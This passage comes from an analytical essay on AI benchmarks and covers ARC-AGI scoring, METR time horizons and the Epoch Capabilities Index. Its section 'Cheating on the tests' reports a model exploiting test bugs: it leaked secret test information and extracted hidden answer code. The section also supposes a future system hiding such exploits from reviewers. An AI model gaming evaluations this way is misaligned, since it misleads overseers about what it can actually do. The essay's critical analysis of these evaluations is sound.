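Although people don't appear in the formula, Chollet calls a human frame of reference "necessary" for a practical test. He rejects Legg and Hutter's rival definition, universal intelligence, because they tried to do without one.

His main reason is that a measure of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, a claim he bases partly on the "no free lunch" theorems. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but would be helpless in the atmosphere of Jupiter. Human thinking is specialised too. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but bad at finding the longest. Chollet thinks the tasks relevant to people are the only range researchers can meaningfully assess at present.

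He also wants the systems under comparison to start with similar knowledge, because measuring exactly how much each one already knows is impractical. As the starting point he chose Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology about what people know from birth. It covers objects that persist and move as wholes, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and basic geometry. A test that requires nothing else should be fair to both people and machines, though Chollet admits that psychologists have not settled what people know from birth.

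In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues agree that researchers should measure how fast a system learns new tasks, but reject the comparison with people. They propose that the field aim instead for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that could learn to outperform people at anything people do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do at all. They argue that Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only because other people are worse. Programs that improve through self-play can pass human level without imitating anyone, so a human benchmark may needlessly confine testing to human tasks.

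This objection is strongest for systems above human level, because a test made only of tasks that people can solve will eventually have an item ceiling, even if it measures efficiency. But Goldfeder and colleagues don't offer a replacement test. They don't specify which tasks count as useful or explain how to separate fast learning from prior knowledge, which was the problem Chollet set out to solve.

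### The fall of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet's first test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and has to draw exactly the grid the rule produces from it.

The test gives everyone the same few examples and counts the puzzles they solve, rather than computing Chollet's quotient. Chollet acknowledged that it would be more direct to measure how much feedback a solver needs before it gets a task right.

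*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles and together solved every one. The item ceiling was therefore close to human level from the beginning, but machines took years to reach it. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models made little progress until late 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason step by step before answering.

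ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the originals. The best contest entry in 2025 scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% a year later and that the winner scored 91.25%.

Commercial models did better still. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. On ARC-AGI-1, ten releases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all score 98.5%, so the test is saturated.

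Some of this skill may come from training on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, gives one piece of evidence in its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Models receive the grids as digits. The foundation's prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or say which colour each digit stood for, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. Its training data evidently included ARC material, though it's unclear how much this raised its score. The foundation suspects that leading models have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it.

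*PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a system that draws the right grid has a rule that it could reuse on closely related problems. A count of correct grids doesn't show whether the system has such a rule.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player is told which controls are available, but not what they do or how to win. Depending on the game, the controls can include up to five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

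Each game has several levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic mechanics, while later ones combine everything the player has learned. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. To check that two games were different enough, the designers tried to write one program that solved both. If it was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar.

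Twenty-five of the 135 games are public. The foundation uses 55 private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should be of limited help.

#### The human tests

The foundation recruited more than 450 members of the public for 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. They received about $130 plus $5 for each game they solved, and had one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level.

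The foundation therefore describes the test as 100% solvable by humans, but this doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers the public games, which are the easier ones. People completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. A system that completes every game therefore already does much better than most individuals.

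#### Counting actions

An action is a turn in which the player gives a command that affects the game. Reasoning, calls to software tools and retries inside the model don't count. Other tests use the time people need as their yardstick, but here it is the number of actions. For each level that a system completes, the basic score is

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. If the ratio were not squared, a system that took twice as many actions would score 50%, which the foundation considered too generous. In official tests of leading models, a run stops at five times the human figure, so a completed level cannot score below 4%.

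The human figure was originally the second-best result among the people tested. After the launch, the foundation changed it to the median, using the slower of the two middle results when the number of players was even. Suppose five people finished a level in 20, 24, 30, 40 and 60 actions. A system that took 30 would have scored (24/30)², or 64%, under the old rule, but scores 100% under the new one. ARC Prize said luck had affected the old figure too much, because an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest route. In practice, the changes to the scoring raised people's and systems' scores by only about half a percentage point.

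The median covers only people who completed the level, so on a level that three out of ten people finished, the "median human" is the middle one of those three.

The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Before that, a player who was far ahead of the human figure on every level but one could not get 100% for the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* applies the new limit after squaring, but the formula in the technical report applies it before, which would allow about 132%.

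The score for a whole game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. Extra credit on one level can make up for a weak result on another, but the total can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A system that finishes only the first four of five levels gets at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or 66.7%, and one that finishes all five gets at most 100%.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

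At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the official list with 0.50%. In early July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78%. Later that month, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for the Anthropic model of that name.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September with two very different scores, depending on the harness used. A harness is the software that gives a model tools and memory and runs it through a test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter uses features from the model's developer to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

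According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. At maximum reasoning effort, it scored 98.6% with the adapter. In that run, it used fewer actions than the human figure on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

The low action counts surprised the foundation, which had expected even a system able to finish the games to need many more attempts than people to discover the rules. Instead, leading models either failed to work out a game or, once they understood it, played about as efficiently as people. Astra recorded the state of each game in a compact, code-like notation that it invented as it played.

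By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 used a provider adapter. The test no longer separates the leading models well from one another, but it still separates them from weaker ones. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

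### How the cap hides a lead

Suppose the human figure for a level is 60 actions. The table shows what five systems would score under the published scoring rules.

| System's actions | Human actions / system's actions | Ratio squared | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 1.15 |
| 29 | 2.07 | 4.28 | 1.15 |
| 15 | 4.00 | 16.00 | 1.15 |

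The system that takes 29 actions saves about as much as Astra did on average. It gets the same score as a system that takes 50 actions or one that takes 15. Each would score 100% if it played like this on every level.

ARC-AGI-3 therefore has a reference ceiling slightly above the human figure. The cap prevents a two-action exploit on one level from dominating the average. But when one leading model scores 100% and another 99%, the difference comes from levels where the second model failed or was slow. The scores don't show which model learns faster on the levels where both beat people.

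The raw ratio does show this, and the foundation could publish it for every model without changing the games. Action counts also form a ratio scale, although needing half as many actions doesn't make a system twice as intelligent.

### The score depends on the harness

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that many reports had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness and Astra had not. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

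The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result with the standard harness. Its scores with the standard harness were also erratic, at 35.2% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% with low effort.

The standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions. The adapter is arguably better for comparing a model with people, because the people in the tests could remember their earlier reasoning without writing it down. The Decoder quotes Chollet as accepting general-purpose settings available to every customer, as long as the tester reports them along with the cost. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test.

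Custom harnesses can raise ARC-AGI-3 scores without making a model better at learning. In one experiment, researchers built a harness after studying three public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on another game but left it at 0% on a different one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported score of 100% on the public games with a custom harness, and the foundation keeps such results separate from its official ones.

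### Thinking costs nothing in the score

The action count doesn't really cover computation, although the technical report presents it as one number that covers data, time, computation and risk. A system that simulates thousands of possible moves before it acts uses no more actions than one that finds the same move immediately.

Astra's run at maximum effort with the adapter cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. People received about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. These figures aren't directly comparable, since people often failed and their pay had to cover their time, but they show that a system can use actions more efficiently than people and still cost more money. ARC Prize also estimated that the energy a brain uses in one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

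Cost can also distinguish systems with the same score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that ARC systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. ARC Prize lists cost next to the score, which seems better than combining the two. Which one matters more depends on the use. In a laboratory where each experiment takes a month, a system that needs half as many experiments may be worth a very large computing bill.

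### Practice on similar games

The number of actions a model takes measures its experience during the test, but Chollet's formula also divides by priors. A model that has trained on thousands of similar games will need fewer actions, just as an experienced player does, so its low count would partly reflect that earlier training.

The foundation tries to prevent this by using private games and excluding systems that developers prepared specifically for the test. However, it tests commercial models through an interface that doesn't reveal their training data. The rise from below 1% to nearly 100% could come from better general learning, training on similar games, or both, and there is no way to tell which from the scores. People also differ in how many video games they have played, though the designers tried to make the test games unlike existing ones.

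A test on unrelated work can show how far the ability extends. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave both models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and neither met the standard the group sets for its employees. Real work also requires knowledge and judgment that the games leave out, so this result doesn't prove that the models had practised on similar games. ARC Prize says that its games, which have fixed rules and goals, are far simpler than the real world, and that Astra's result on them does not show that it is an artificial general intelligence.

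### Every level has a shortest solution

Removing the cap would extend the scale, but not indefinitely. If the shortest solution to the 60-action level takes 12 actions, no system can achieve a ratio above 5. Most systems would stay below that because they need some actions to learn how the game works. The technical report estimates how many by comparing the shortest route for a player who already knows the rules with the best first attempts by people.

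Luck also matters more near the minimum number of actions. A system that happens to try the right button first may finish in fewer actions than a better learner that tries a different one first. Averaging over many games reduces this problem, but systems that explore as well as possible would still tie.

Harder games would leave more room to compare superhuman systems, but the foundation excludes any game that fewer than two of its human testers can finish. ARC-AGI-3 would therefore have an item ceiling even without the cap. If no person could solve a game, but one superhuman system solved it in 500 actions and another in 5,000, the game would clearly separate the two systems. Scoring it would require a different unit, since there would be no human action count to divide by.

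In 2019, Chollet suggested a way to get such games. A "teacher" program would keep generating tasks that are new and difficult for a particular system but within its reach. It would draw on an outside source of complexity, such as the real world, so that nobody could master the test by working out how the program generates tasks. But if each system had its own teacher, the systems would face different tasks, and an examiner would need a shared set of tasks to compare them.

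## Task-time horizons

ARC-AGI-3 compares systems with people by counting actions. METR, a research nonprofit, instead uses the time people need to complete a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed this measure, called the 50% task-completion time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours.

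The scale has no highest value, so the score isn't capped at a human result. An agent could in principle have a horizon of ten years, but to measure it, METR would need tasks of about that length and a way to know how long people take to do them.

### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
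2. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the human time is two hours.
3. The AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR rescores them.
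5. METR fits a logistic success curve to the agent's results, with the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty.
6. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the length at which it gives 80%.

The logarithm makes every doubling count as one step, so the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from eight hours to 16. With H as the 50% horizon, t as the task's human time and β as the slope, the curve is

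P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. A 32-hour task is one doubling longer than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^0.6), or about 35%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 16 / 2^2.31, or about 3.2 hours.

| Human time of the task | Chance of success |
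|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

The same agent would have a 99% horizon of less than five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The 80% horizon is read from the fitted curve rather than measured separately. METR (2026) points out that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks independently. If an agent improves only on very long tasks, the best-fitting curve may become flatter, which can lower the agent's 80% horizon even though it has become no worse at any task.

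A 50% success rate also combines variation between tasks with variation between attempts at the same task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human completion time alone is therefore a limited guide to which tasks are hard for an agent.

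### Human working time, not running time

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, though people often take it to mean that the agent can work alone for 16 hours. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go. An agent that finishes a 16-hour task in one hour gets the same credit as one that needs ten hours, and an agent that runs for three days on a one-hour task and fails gets none.

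A long task also has to be one piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks rather than a single 1,000-hour task, because many people or copies of a model could divide them. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

METR times professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average but are new to the project. It compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the software might do an eight-hour task in much less time, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that employee does in a day.

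The horizon for one kind of work does not apply to other kinds. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

### Running out of long tasks

The first version of METR's task suite had 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded it to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured human times, one fewer than before. The times for the other 26 were estimates.

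Cost is one likely reason. If four professionals attempt a 40-hour task, METR may have to pay for 160 hours of work, and if all four fail, it still won't have a measurement of how long the task takes a human.

The new suite changed the results for existing models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's horizon fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR also switched testing software, but found that this accounted for a relatively small share of the changes.

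With recent models moving up and older ones moving down, progress looked faster:

| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run doubling time barely changed, though its calculation still included old estimates for the earliest models. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The measured doubling time therefore depends partly on which tasks are in the suite.

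The shortage of long tasks became obvious a few weeks later. Ajeya Cotra, who had recently joined METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

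METR needs both tasks that an agent can solve and harder ones that it can't to locate the agent's horizon. Understanding AI explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left too few failures to determine the upper end of the curve. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

According to METR (2026), no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, less than half the upper limit of 66 hours. The choice of tasks alone could often double or halve a result. The calculation also became more fragile as the best models solved more of the suite. METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. The correction lowered recent results by up to 20%.

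In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current task suite. This is an item ceiling, because the formula works as well at 100 hours as at one, but the suite has almost no tasks of that length to fit it to.

The ceiling was below the task lengths that mattered most for METR's forecasts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's announcement of the original research, projected that agents would complete month-long projects by the end of the decade if the trend continued. A month is roughly 167 working hours, about 3.4 doublings above 16 hours. At 131 days per doubling, an agent would go from 16 hours to a month in a little over a year, and the suite would provide almost no evidence of when it reached that level.

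### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which looks at abilities that could speed up AI research. It uses both time horizons and METR's own index, the MCI.

METR's update added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially. Longer tasks raise the item ceiling, but using estimated times makes the meaning of a given horizon less certain.

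Kinniment and colleagues also added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers marked the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models got somewhat better at designing tests. METR rated those from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar". Evidently a design could be near or just above the bar and still not be good enough for METR to want to use it.

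Developers train models heavily on problems with answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Training a model to choose a promising research direction is harder, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. A test suite made only of checkable tasks could therefore overstate models' general progress.

But tasks that need a human judge bring back the grader ceiling, since METR's researchers may not notice that a brilliant test is better than a good one. Evaluating philosophical arguments has the same problem if expert opinion is the answer key, because a model that judged better than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. Models are still below that ceiling, so the tasks can still show improvement. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check.

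METR (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on a contest called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, together with information from Anthropic. In this type of speedrun, entrants train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two systems that both beat the human record can still get different times, so the task can separate strong systems without an estimate of how long a person would need. However, one contest is a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

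### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in these times, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by a modest 14%.

A shared error in all the human times would matter more. People differ a lot in speed, and the people METR hired might all be faster or slower than typical experts. If the error were as large as the usual difference between two people, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A horizon measured at 16 hours could then actually be 7 or 37 hours.

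Another problem is that METR averages only the successful human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. If two people finish a task in four hours and two others give up after ten, METR records four hours, even though the other two would probably have needed much longer. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. This makes sense because doubling every human time would double every horizon but leave the growth rate the same. Only an error that depends on task length would change the growth rate.

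ErnestScribbler notes that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, an error of this kind that the public data can't rule out. Suppose the tasks that took them 16 hours would have taken the people who timed the one-hour tasks 32 hours. An apparent rise from one hour to 16 would then really be a rise from one to 32, or five doublings instead of four.

*how to game the metr plot* points out that the suite had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models' horizons fell in 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its result by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. A reply to the post accepts that single measurements are noisy and easy to manipulate, but argues that the exponential trend also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other data. That is a good defence of the trend up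 to 2025, but it gives less support to a claim that progress has recently sped up, which depends on a few models and the least reliable part of the scale.

### Are all doublings equally hard?

Even if the human times were perfectly accurate, doubling the time horizon might represent a large improvement at one task length and a small one at another. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 AI systems. METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

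METR's model assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model allows a curve and also estimates how hard each task is for AI systems from their successes and failures. It predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's model did.

The resulting line was close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly harder for these systems than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

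Horizons in hours are a good ratio scale of human working time, but even their logarithms are not quite an interval scale of AI ability. On the flat stretch, where tasks that take humans longer are barely harder for AI, a small improvement could double a model's horizon several times. Part of the rapid growth after GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, may have come from this. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they recommend reading them together with charts of how human time relates to AI difficulty, particularly when METR adds longer tasks. There might be another flat stretch above 16 hours that the present data could not reveal.

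*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones lower an agent's 80% horizon by more than the easy ones raise it. But METR's curve averages over the suite's tasks at each length, so the size of the correction depends on how well a simple S-shaped curve describes those averages. As with errors in the human times, a correction of the same size for every model would hardly affect the growth rate. The post estimates that the correction would change forecasts by at most about a year.

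#### Comparing reliability with people

People fail at long tasks too, so an agent with a 50% success rate may already be more reliable than a person. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore defines a horizon as the task length up to which a model succeeds more often than people do. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

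The crossing point can move faster than METR's 50% horizon. Suppose people have a 50% chance of success on 16-hour tasks and their curve has a slope of 0.3, while the model's slope is 0.6. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours matches people on one-hour tasks, where both succeed 77% of the time. If that horizon doubles to eight hours, the crossing point doubles twice, from one hour to four.

This comparison is useful for deciding when a system has caught up with people, but it has a reference ceiling when used to rank systems that have already done so. If a model is more reliable than people at every task length, the two curves never cross and the horizon is infinite. An even better model would get the same result.

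### Cheating on the tests

With automatic scoring, METR does not have to judge each answer by hand, but an agent may find a way to get a good score without doing the task. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In some runs, the model's trial submission contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

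The horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. None of the three ways to treat cheating runs is clearly right. An agent that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can make the horizon too short. Counting it as a success gives credit for finding a bug, which the test was not meant to measure. Leaving the runs out removed all the results for several of the long tasks from which METR would have learned the most about the model.

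METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Longer tasks would not solve this problem, and they might make it worse by giving an agent more time to search for weaknesses. METR's human reviewers catch some exploits, but the accuracy of the score depends on their ability to recognise them. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment. If a later system hid its exploits well enough, the reviewers would record a longer horizon without reason to doubt it. METR believes that the wording of instructions affects how often agents cheat, so test designers could make cheating less likely by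 changing the wording.

### Horizons inside AI companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared long horizons on test tasks with figures for real work at OpenAI and Google. He took 80% horizons from the companies' publications. METR had not measured the same models, so the comparison figures are extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index.

For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In a second comparison, Naam used an estimate of 26.7 hours for the most capable model available on 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

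Naam's first comparison is fairer because it uses the same models on both sides. The second, which uses the 26.7-hour figure, compares the companies' internal results with the best model from any developer, so part of the gap may only reflect another company's lead. The 26.7-hour figure is also far outside the range METR measured. With a slope of 0.6, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 132 hours, more than four times the longest task in the suite METR used until November. The second comparison is therefore evidence against the extrapolation, not against a horizon METR measured.

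Impossible tasks could also explain part of the gap. Naam discusses this objection, along with doubts about the Epoch index and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead. METR checks its tasks before using them, but employees may ask an AI system for things that no one could do with the information given. Suppose 15% of requests at every length are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon would drop from 3.2 hours to about 39 minutes with no change in the agent's ability.

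That would account for a factor of five in this example, much less than 33. Most of the rest probably comes from the difference between tidy test tasks and ordinary work. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found its models weaker on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. Hong's tests of six models on real work at Epoch AI suggest the same.

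Naam is right that nobody should read a test horizon as the length of job an employer can hand over to a model. But the internal figures don't rule out using the horizon to measure progress on well-defined tasks, and they also have limits. For example, employees try harder things as the systems improve, so a horizon based on their requests could grow slowly even if the models were improving quickly.

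### Tasks that no person can finish

A horizon of 100 hours is easy to understand because many people have done 100-hour projects, but the meaning of a 100-year horizon is much less clear. METR calculates human time from successful attempts. If no person had found a particular proof, there would be no successful attempt to time, and an expert would have to guess how long it would take.

An experienced programmer can estimate a 20-hour job by comparing it with similar jobs. For an unsolved problem in mathematics, one expert might guess five years and another 500. Those guesses differ by a factor of 100, or about 6.6 doublings, which is nearly two and a half years of AI progress at 131 days per doubling.

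Failed attempts also become much more important. Suppose 1,000 mathematicians each spend two years on a problem and one of them solves it. METR averages only the successful attempts, so it would count this as a two-year task, but the total human effort was 2,000 years. The two figures differ by a factor of 1,000, whereas allowing for failures on the tasks in METR's suite changed the horizons by less than half.

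If 50 people build something over 20 years, its human time could be counted as 20 years or 1,000. METR's rule about divisible work suggests that 1,000 is too many, because some people worked on separate parts at the same time. But 20 may be too few, since one person would need longer to do the same work alone. The two answers are 5.6 doublings apart, or about two years of progress at the same rate. One person might never finish the project if it needs several kinds of expertise that take a lifetime to acquire.

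The time a person needs for a task also depends on their tools. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by hand takes a million single-digit multiplications, or about 278 hours at one per second. With a computer, it takes almost no time. METR avoids this problem within its suite by generally giving people and agents the same tools. An examiner defining a 100-year task would have to decide which century's tools the hypothetical person has and whether they may build better ones during the task.

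*The “Length” of “Horizons”* asks whether the concept of a time horizon makes sense even for human ability. Its examples are Isaac Newton and James Watt, whose unusual achievements are hard to describe as an ability to complete longer tasks. If most people could not have developed Newton's physics in any amount of time, the task has no completion time for them, and the time Newton took would reflect Newton more than the task.

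The opposite case is a problem that one person in 100,000 solves in ten minutes and nobody else can solve. METR's method would rate it as a ten-minute task. It could be at level 5 for reasoning on Zhou and colleagues' demand scales, because they treat time as only one of 18 demands. Problems that few people can solve often take a long time, but an AI system could get far better at problems that need a rare insight without much change in its time horizon.

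A task without a human completion time can still help compare AI systems. If one system solves it regularly and another never does, the first is better at that task. Nguyen and Fithian's method already estimates a task's difficulty partly from how AI systems perform on it, which doesn't require human times. Without any human times, however, the resulting scale would no longer be in hours. Nguyen and Fithian say the Epoch Capabilities Index makes this trade-off, giving up an easily interpreted unit in order to combine many different benchmarks.

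## The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each AI model. The research group Epoch AI built it to compare models over periods long enough for individual benchmarks to saturate. Its scale has no human unit, so it avoids a problem with METR's time horizon, which is hard to interpret when no person can finish the task.

### How many benchmarks become one scale

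The method comes from Ho and colleagues, who give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the logistic success curve applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single task, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around the 50% point. If all the tasks are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a small improvement takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

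Software estimates all these numbers together by searching for the values that best reproduce the known scores. This doesn't require a score for every model on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs.

An example with three models and two benchmarks shows how the scale continues after a benchmark saturates. Suppose benchmark X has a difficulty of 0, and both X and a harder benchmark, Y, have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on X, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 88% on X, so its capability is 2. B scores 27% on Y, which puts its capability one unit below Y's difficulty, so Y's difficulty is 3. Model C scores 88% on Y, which puts its capability two units above Y's difficulty, at 5.

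| Model | Score on X | Score on Y | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
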